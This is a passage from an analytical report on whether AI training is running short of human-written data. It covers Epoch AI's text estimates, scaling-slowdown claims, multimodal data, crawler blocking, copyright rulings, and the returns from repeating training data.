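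Epoch AI has since widened the question to include images, video and audio. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a range of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens' worth of training data by 2030. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes data as the most uncertain of the limits in the study, which also covered power and chip production. Epoch's later report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that AI training is likely to keep growing through 2030. The 2024 figure seems to be Epoch's most recent detailed estimate of the stock of text, since none of the ten newest items in its *Data Insights* series in autumn 2026 updates it.

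### What counts as good text?

The definition of "high quality" text changed between the two versions of the forecast. In 2022, text qualified based on its source, but by 2024 it qualified if models trained on it performed well. This change, rather than new writing, raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and a better filter could raise it again.

The right choice of data also depends on the skills a developer wants the model to have, as Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged. They estimated that there are up to 170 million scientific papers in English, with about 6,000 words each. That is about 1 trillion words, or roughly 0.4 per cent of a stock of 300 trillion tokens. A developer who wants a model to learn chemistry could run out of chemistry papers while nearly all of the web remained unused, and the overall forecast would show no shortage.

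The forecast also divides text into usable and unusable, but quality varies by degree. If developers take the best pages first, each addition will help a little less, so they would notice a shortage gradually, well before their datasets were as large as the whole stock.

Removing duplicates makes the count more meaningful, because a model learns little more from a thousand copies of a press release than from one. But the result depends on how similar two pages must be to count as copies. Menus and other clutter also inflate the raw figure. When Villalobos and colleagues examined 1,000 pages from a carefully cleaned collection, the average was only about 640 tokens, a third of what they assumed for pages in Google's index. If cleaned pages across the index are equally short, 250 billion of them would hold 160 trillion tokens, including poor and repetitive pages. That is just above the 60 to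 150 trillion tokens of distinct good text implied by the forecast, which suggests that the upper half of that range may be too high.

Deduplicated web text is a reasonable measure of how much text a developer can collect with a web crawler, but it leaves out private messages and undigitised books, so it is a poor measure of how much people have written.

### Pages written by machines

AI systems now write a large share of new web pages, which makes human text harder to count. Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Graphite, which found that AI generated more than half of newly published online content from January 2025. The latest point on Graphite's chart is 51.7 per cent. In its headline, Graphite made the claim only for articles, which leaves out forum posts, comments and much else. Any such figure also depends on how reliably the researchers can recognise machine-written text.

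People wrote most of the existing stock of text before chatbots were common, so the AI-written share of new pages is a poor guide to the share of the whole stock. Epoch expects the amount of text on the indexed web to grow by 50 per cent by 2030, from 510 trillion tokens to 765 trillion. If AI wrote half of the addition, there would be about 640 trillion tokens of human text, 17 per cent less than the total. On the 2.4-fold trend, developers would then use up the human text two or three months earlier. Even if AI wrote the entire addition, they would use it up less than six months earlier.

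Machine-written pages also make these counts less reliable. Google's page counts include them along with pages written by people. The sampling method assumes that words are as common in the index as in the sample, but the researchers tested this only on pages from 2013 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If chatbots use some words much more often than people do, totals based on those words will now be misleading. Chatbots also weaken Epoch's projection of future text, which assumes that the average internet user produces a constant amount, because one person can now generate and publish a hundred pages in an afternoon.

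Developers who want only human text have to filter out machine-written text, and they will make mistakes. Suppose AI wrote half of all new pages, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the human ones. The developer loses a tenth of the new human text, and one in ten of the remaining pages is machine-written. Copies of the web from before ChatGPT's release avoid most of this problem, but they contain nothing that people have written since.

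## Has a data shortage already slowed AI?

The central forecast is that AI training will have used all public human text by 2028, but claims that a lack of data was already slowing AI go back to November 2024. Within about a week of each other, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were gaining less from larger models than they had hoped, as Booth recounted in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024).

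The most detailed reports concerned Orion, the model OpenAI was developing to succeed GPT-4. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (2025), a summary of the press reports, says OpenAI employees found that Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 at some tasks. Bloomberg reported similar problems with the next versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI had also formed a team to work out how to keep improving its models as training data ran short. That team's task is the only reported fact that links the weak results to data, and a shortage of money or chips could explain the rest equally well.

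In public, the companies denied that anything was wrong. Anthropic told Booth it had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people had found an argument against scaling at every stage, and running out of data was just the latest. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, didn't answer Booth's questions, though Google's chief executive promised "more to come" after an experimental Gemini model topped a popular leaderboard. If Hinton reports him correctly, Hassabis expects models to generate more of their own data, which would be a reason to keep scaling even when text runs short.

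Booth pointed out that almost everyone in the argument had a stake in it. Amodei's company depended on continued progress. Ilya Sutskever, who by then said the gains from bigger models had levelled off, had just founded a company with less computing power than its rivals.

### Did Orion fall short of the scaling law?

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The model could have disappointed people while still following the scaling law, which implies diminishing returns. Even when the larger run has all the data it needs, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss that scaling can remove by only about a third. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said around that time that each improvement now took exponentially more effort. The scaling law predicts this even without a data shortage, so his remark is poor evidence of one.

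Expectations were also high. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be writing PhD theses by then. He added that GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 33 months later. GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, checked whether GPT-4.5 did as well as that tenfold increase should allow. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve between releases, so the differences in the models' scores should come mostly from compute. tmychow used the relationship between compute and scores in these models to project from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or slightly better.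 The check assumes that OpenAI's models gain from compute at the same rate as Meta's, but it is the most direct public test of whether the largest pretraining run of its time underperformed, and it suggests that it did not.

GPT-4.5 was still a poor product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and considered this "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens, 15 times that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model.

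### What the sceptics claim

Sutskever made the best-known statement of the data argument on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. He said that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet", and that pretraining as people knew it "will unquestionably end", according to Reuters' *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says* (2024). He compared data to fossil fuel. He still expected AI to reach superintelligence by other methods. The Decoder lists the three he suggested: systems that act on their own, synthetic data, and more computing when a model answers.

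Almost a year later, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that companies had loved pretraining as a low-risk investment because they knew they would get something from adding compute and data. He still called the data "very clearly finite", although he had gathered from posts on Twitter that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research.

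By then, his main complaint was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", rather than that text was in short supply. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data but understands more deeply what he or she knows. If so, the problem is sample efficiency, and the existing text would be more than enough for a model that learned as people do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, puts even less weight on the amount of data. In a March 2022 article, he claimed that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was "hitting a wall". His main argument was that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding. He also warned that these laws are observed regularities that can stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. In November 2024 he told Booth that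 the slowdown he believed had come might be due to the limits of the technique or a lack of fresh data.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked in reply that AI was not hitting a wall and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance, as Marcus recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). The joke was about whether progress had stopped and did not address whether data might one day limit it.

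Marcus argued in 2025 that scaling compute and data had failed to produce human-level AI. One of his examples was Grok 3, which still got basic mathematics and spelling wrong even though its developer, xAI, had trained it with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. A model can make such errors and still improve a great deal on average. Epoch AI scores Grok 3 about eight points above Grok 2 on its index of general capability, more than the index had risen in the first year after GPT-4.

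### What the capability trend shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores over time. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. This is an acceleration of 85 per cent, although Epoch AI's summary gives 90 per cent. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, but even the low end is an acceleration.

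A later analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, separates reasoning models from the rest. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best scores from models without reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. The table shows a few of the scores.

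| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

These scores show no sign of a slowdown in late 2024, even among models without reasoning. The models cited as evidence of one were improving faster than before. GPT-4o scored only 2.6 points higher than GPT-4 after 14 months, while GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-4o after less than ten. The scores are uncertain by several points, however, and the gains can't all be attributed to pretraining because developers were also improving the later stages of training.

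The dates in the two analyses don't quite match. The interval for the bend ends in August 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. This is probably because the first analysis requires its two lines to meet. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend, and two lines that must meet can fit a jump only if the bend comes before it.

It is less clear how far the acceleration extends beyond mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Those three draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and so supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual tasks, without outside tools. It shows steady progress with no acceleration, but its data cover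 only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change.

Marcus had predicted something like this in February 2025. He said companies were demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and coding because they could generate large amounts of verified data there, and he doubted that the method would work in the open-ended world. Three months before that, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had told Booth that good data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Models still improved quickly where computers could check their answers, despite the lack of human examples.

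Sutskever suspects that test scores exaggerate the progress. He told Patel that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks partly with the tests in mind, and he compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then does less well at other work. If he is right, the 14 points a year overstate how much more useful models have become, though he was talking about the models of 2025.

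### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

Pretraining could have slowed while AI as a whole sped up, because developers found a way to improve their models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that follows it. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made tripling the small amount of post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining.

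Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pretrain and the same amount to post-train. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. GPT-5 came five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher on the index. At the rate models without reasoning improve, that gain would have taken about two years.

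OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. It thinks OpenAI also lacked enough post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments. So a data shortage may have shaped GPT-5, but the scarce data was tasks for a model to practise on, which people have to design, rather than web pages.

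A shortage of web text is a less likely reason for the smaller run. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. At 20 tokens per parameter, that requires about 58 trillion tokens, slightly less than the lowest estimate of distinct good text implied by Epoch AI's forecast. By that estimate, there was enough text for the run, though OpenAI may not have been able or willing to use all of it, and training a smaller model for longer would have required more text.

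The best models of this period provide little evidence about whether pretraining still works at much larger scales, because few developers tried it. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, as it did for the very largest runs, they would have used more than fifty times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI's index also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its separate trend for non-reasoning models ends in February 2025.

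Developers could not rely on post-training alone for long. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year, after which post-training would use as much compute as pretraining and total training compute would have to grow again. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good pretraining data or practice tasks prevented this. The year has passed and the index is still rising at the same rate, so if a data shortage has begun to limit pretraining, the scores do not yet show it.

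### What would show a data limit

The right measurements would make it fairly easy to answer Hinton's open question of whether the scaling trend is petering out. A developer would train two series of models with increasing compute, one on a fixed dataset and the other on datasets that grow with compute, and then measure every model's loss on the same unseen text.

For a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the refitted scaling law predicts a loss of 1.886 if the text grows tenfold, but 1.909 if all the extra compute goes into parameters and the text stays the same. That gap of 0.023 is nearly as large as the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose scores on an exam differed by seven points. If the newest models fell on the fixed-data curve, their developers would be short of data, but any slowdown would have another cause if the models fell on the curve for growing data.

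Developers don't publish such curves for their largest models, but in November 2026 OpenAI released something close to them. It reported how well its models predict unseen computer code after pretraining alone, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) called this rare transparency and took the results as support for the claim in his title.

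The results are good evidence that pretraining still produces gains, but weaker evidence about a data shortage. The chart arranges the models by date and doesn't show their compute or the size of their datasets, so steady improvement could hide a steep rise in the compute and data used. Code is also a favourable case, because a developer can have a model write new programs and keep the ones that run correctly as training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's AI100 study had reported less than two weeks earlier that scaling was hitting limits. Both findings can be right if models are still improving but each gain takes more resources than the last.

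Smaller experiments suggest that developers have made a lot of progress by improving their data instead of just adding to it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better datasets had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these runs used 10^19 operations, about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total. A run of that size needs only about 6 billion tokens, so the experiment measures the value of good text when text is plentiful. It is unknown how much of that gain would remain when a developer needs tens of trillions of tokens and can't discard most of the web.

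### Cost, chips, power and safety pauses

A data shortage makes each additional unit of compute less effective at lowering the loss. Most other possible causes of a slowdown, such as expensive chips or a lack of electricity, can make a developer train a smaller model or train it later, but they don't change how much a given amount of compute and text lowers the loss.

Hardware did cause problems in training GPT-4.5. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster of computers had enough compute, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. He said the next tenfold increase would require a system that keeps working when parts of it fail. In 2024, Sevilla had estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need up to a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster contained.

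A shortage of chips or power is a weaker explanation for GPT-5. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while the training runs of the best models grew slowly, which left the companies with more compute relative to the size of a run than before. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and the rest for training runs and serving users.

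In 2026, cost became a more plausible cause of a slowdown. The Economist calculated, in an article Infobae published in Spanish as *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026), that AI would need about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a normal return. That is nearly a tenth of what all workers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD earn today. Investors who doubt that AI will earn that much could slow the growth of training runs even if text were unlimited.

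Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that by December 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed slowing development of the most advanced models for safety reasons, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation by at least six weeks, until January. It adds that the delay could please shareholders, since only 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year went on serving paid use. A pause like this would flatten the capability index for a while, and nobody could tell it from a data shortage by looking at the index alone.

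## Which human data remain unused, and who may use them?

Epoch AI's forecast counts the text that a search engine can reach. It leaves out videos, private messages, paper archives, conversations with chatbots, and new material that AI companies pay experts to write. Some of these sources are larger than the public text, but a model learns different things from them, and many belong to people who haven't agreed to their use.

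### Video and images

In an interview with the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean disputed the idea that the world is running out of training data, according to digifella's *Jeff Dean on AI’s Future* (2026). He argued that much of the world's video remains unused. Google owns YouTube, so it has easier access to video than its rivals do.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens and the images to 300 trillion. Together that is more than three times the raw text of the indexed web. Both figures are rough, because the number of tokens in a minute of video depends on how many frames a developer keeps and how finely the model divides each frame.

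Using visual data would not postpone a shortage for long, even on generous assumptions. If every visual token were as useful for training as a token of good text, the usable stock would grow from 300 trillion to 1,950 trillion tokens. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would use up the extra data in just over two years.

Video could teach a model things that people rarely write down because everyone knows them, such as how a full cup spills when someone carries it too fast. But successive frames are nearly identical, which makes much of the data repetitive, and processing it takes a great deal of computing power. Whoever made the video usually owns the rights.

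### Do pictures improve language and reasoning?

If images can replace text as training data, training on them should lower a model's loss on text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Than Seeing* by training pairs of models at six sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters for each token. Every model was trained on about 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of web material that mixes text with images. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received blank padding in their place. Everything else, including the captions, was the same.

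The images made almost no difference to the loss on plain text. The gap between paired models averaged 0.006 per cent and never exceeded 0.13 per cent. Average scores on 15 language tests were also close. The images helped with spatial problems described entirely in words, on which the largest model scored 44.3 per cent with them and 39.9 per cent without. The most consistent gains came in tasks such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. Model size mattered far more than images. Without images, the score rose from 15.1 per cent for the smallest model to 39.9 per cent for the largest.

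Video gave a similar result in experiments at Meta and New York University. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models that also received about 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video left predictions of ordinary web text as good as before or slightly better, but made predictions of a different collection of writing slightly worse. Images with captions worsened text predictions more, perhaps because captions are unlike other prose. The researchers also found that vision needs much more data than language, so a model would need a large part of the world's video just to learn to see well.

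In both studies the models had plenty of text. Wu and colleagues' largest model had more than 80 text tokens per parameter, four times the usual recommendation. The studies therefore didn't measure how much pictures would help a developer who had run out of text.

Pictures can improve reasoning when they contain information that the text has lost. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, continued training existing models on a collection of scientific PDFs. One version of each model learned from text extracted from the pages, and another from images of the same pages. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 79.3 per cent after training on the images and 76.2 per cent after training on the extracted text. Without either, it scored 77.8 per cent, so about half of the difference came from the extracted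 text making the model worse.

Page images had the greatest advantage on test questions with many figures, equations and tables, and none on questions that were mostly prose. The images also needed about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the text. Developers may therefore be able to get more out of the scientific papers they already have, which matters because the supply is small.

### Private text, archives and conversations

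Developers are short of text they can get, although people are still writing plenty. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the text online, including what search engines can't reach, comes to about 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. By that estimate, five sixths of it lies outside the indexed web. People uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone. At that rate, they take one to three years to upload as much text as the whole indexed web contains.

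Private messages could teach a model how people comfort, persuade and misunderstand each other. Company records may be more valuable. A website usually shows a finished product, while a company's emails, drafts and fault reports show how people made it, including the attempts they abandoned. A model that has to do office work could learn a lot from these records.

Privacy law, contracts and commercial secrecy all restrict the use of private data. There is also a technical problem, because models sometimes repeat their training text. The New York Times alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that ChatGPT can reproduce its articles word for word. A model trained on a hospital's letters could likewise expose them. A company can avoid most of these difficulties by training a model on its own records for its own staff, but then nobody else benefits from the data.

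Undigitised archives pose fewer privacy problems because much of the material is old. They could teach a model about local history and about languages that hardly appear online. Their total size is unknown, but scanning them is unlikely to change the forecast. Even if paper collections held ten times as much text as Epoch AI's highest figure for digitised books, scanning all of it would add only about 24 trillion tokens, or 8 per cent of the usable stock. Someone would also have to pay for the scanning and correct the errors that software makes with faded print and handwriting.

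Conversations with chatbots show what people want from a model more directly than web pages do. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, labelled 1,000 conversations from a public collection of a million ChatGPT sessions. More than 30 per cent asked for creative writing such as stories or role-play, and fewer than 1 per cent were about news. Yet news sites supplied nearly 40 per cent of the text from the largest sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. The users reached ChatGPT through a website for AI developers, so their requests may not be typical.

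Chatbot companies already store such conversations, but their users may not want them used for training. A model wrote roughly half of each conversation, so the data is only partly human.

### How permission shrinks the supply

Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, not to copy certain pages. The owners list the crawlers and pages in a file called robots.txt, but crawler operators can choose whether to comply.

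Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets. They selected the nearly 4,000 domains that had supplied the most text and drew another 10,000 at random. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, to track each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers in mid-2023, which made the crawlers easy to block. Within about a year, the share of tokens from fully restricted sites rose from about 1 per cent to 5–7 per cent overall, and from under 3 per cent to 20–33 per cent among the largest sources. Terms of service restricted roughly half of all tokens in some way, but most crawlers don't read them.

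The audit counted a site as restricted if it fully blocked at least one of the crawlers it tracked, which overstates the loss to any single developer. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while sites with 4.1 per cent blocked Meta.

Blocking was still common in September 2025. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites that month and found that 10.6 per cent of them, and a quarter of the top thousand, blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among news outlets, 55 per cent of those rated highly for factual accuracy blocked it, compared with under 4 per cent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites also enforce their stated rules more consistently than misinformation sites do.

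A developer who respects these requests could therefore get worse text as well as less of it. The evidence so far is mixed. In FineWeb, a large public dataset, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent between the 2020 and 2025 releases. But the share of text that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards.

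Websites have a financial reason to treat AI crawlers differently from search engines. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, according to data from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). OpenAI's crawler copied 1,700 pages per visitor and Anthropic's copied 73,000, so a news site funded by advertising gets almost nothing in return. Shops have less to lose. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that under 10 per cent of the top retailers blocked AI crawlers, while about three quarters of the news publishers in its sample had blocked one of OpenAI's crawlers at some point.

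Cloudflare, which carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. It can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt, as long as it recognises the crawler. It also began testing a scheme that lets websites charge crawlers for each page they copy.

Larger publishers negotiate their own prices. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers with licensing agreements admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. As a result, the amount of text available now differs from one AI company to another.

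### How much does the blocked text matter?

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how respecting these requests affects a model's performance. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from an educational web dataset, and another on the same dataset without the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. Removing those sites cut the dataset by 8 per cent. The second model averaged 42.8 per cent on ten general tests, compared with 42.5 per cent for the first. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, probably because other sites repeat the same facts and sometimes republish whole articles.

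Medicine was an exception. When the researchers continued training a model on permitted text, adding back the blocked medical sites improved its medical knowledge. Specialist material has fewer substitutes elsewhere on the web, so losing it can matter to a biologist even if it barely affects a general chatbot.

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had as much text as they could use, so the comparison shows the effect of missing certain kinds of text, not the effect of having less text overall. The growth rate of datasets gives a rough idea of the second effect. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, developers who lost 8 per cent of the whole stock would reach the limit about five weeks earlier. If they also obeyed terms of service and lost 45 per cent in total, they would reach it about eight months earlier.

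### What the courts have decided

American courts haven't settled whether a developer may train a chatbot on copyrighted work without permission. The main question is whether training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges look mainly at whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that it was fair use to train a language model on books and to scan print books that Anthropic had bought. But he did not excuse the company's downloading of books from pirate sites. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). On Alsup's reasoning, a developer could lawfully obtain a great deal of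 undigitised text by buying old books and scanning them.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* on narrower grounds, finding that the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He warned that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay.

The first federal appeals court ruling on whether AI training is fair use came on 29 September 2026 and went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool with 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by editors at Westlaw, a rival research service. ROSS could have used the court opinions, which were free, but the headnotes were easier. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", as The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use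 Ruling on AI Training* reports. The tool only found existing passages and couldn't write new ones, so the decision leaves open whether training chatbots on copyrighted text is fair use, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains.

The court also counted harm to a developing market for headnotes as training data. If other courts agree, copying without a license where such a market exists could count as depriving the owner of a sale, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Each new licensing deal would then make it harder for other developers to avoid paying. But Chhabria rejected the authors' claim for lost licensing income in the Meta case, so the argument may not succeed against a chatbot developer. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use,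 and The Rio Times had found no decision by 5 November.

### Researchers who use the same archives

Many academics get their web data from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. AI companies use Common Crawl too, so some websites block these nonprofit archives to stop the companies getting their pages indirectly. Others block all crawlers because listing every AI company is too much work. By September 2025, 9.5 per cent of the top million sites blocked Common Crawl, nearly as many as blocked OpenAI.

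Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them not about AI. A historian of the web or a researcher tracking misinformation loses access to blocked sites along with the chatbot companies, and can't afford a licence. Limited access also hampers research on blocking itself. Fan and colleagues had to leave The Guardian out of their timeline of restrictions because they couldn't retrieve its records through the Internet Archive.

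Websites restrict researchers more than the law does. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if it doesn't reproduce the works. But this doesn't help researchers much if their archive no longer has a copy of the page they want to analyse.

### Paying experts to write new data

AI companies can also pay people to write what the web lacks. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions someone might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed checklists defining a good answer. A lawyer's checklist records judgements that rarely appear in a published contract. Developers can also use it to score a model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. Such tasks were scarcer than web pages when OpenAI was training GPT-5.

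Paid writing can't replace web text in bulk. If writers earned $7 an hour and produced 1,000 words in that time, a trillion tokens would cost more than $5 billion and add only a third of 1 per cent to the usable stock of text. The value of paid writing depends on each example teaching a model something new.

Low pay makes it harder to guarantee that people paid to produce training data do the work themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found a worker in Germany who was paid $7 an hour, below the minimum wage, and British job advertisements from the data company Outlier that offered less than the legal minimum of £12.21 an hour. In 2026 New Scientist reported that many of the people paid to train AI were handing in chatbot output as their own work.

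One worker, whom HuffPost Greece calls Alice in its account of the report, said every company she had worked for prohibited this but none could stop it. She told the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. She also said that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts. Another worker had used AI against the rules before being promoted to catch others doing it. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. A third began by checking her work with a chatbot because she was afraid of losing her income. She now uses one model to invent a scenario and another to produce the accompanying documents.

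These accounts don't show how much of the data is affected. In an earlier Swiss experiment, researchers estimated that AI had done 33 to 46 per cent of the work handed in by 44 people on a crowdsourcing site, according to Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai*. The group was small, the tasks were routine, and the estimate relied on recognising machine-written text.

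Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that the worst outcome, in which models deteriorate from training on AI output, is probably not happening, because even 10 per cent human data can prevent it. But the companies are paying workers for knowledge their models lack, and a worker who submits a chatbot's answer gives them something a model could already produce.

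## How much more can be learned from the same data?

A developer who can't get more text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for between one and 1,500 passes over the data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion unique tokens, and an identical model made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher.

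### What a repeated token is worth

Further passes help less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the decline with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so R is 3 after four passes. R* measures how slowly repeated text loses its value, and it was about 15 in their experiments. The formula comes from assuming that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before (about 94 per cent when R* is 15) and adding up the series. D' then replaces D in the scaling law.

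The table applies the formula to one trillion distinct tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 16 trillion | 0% |

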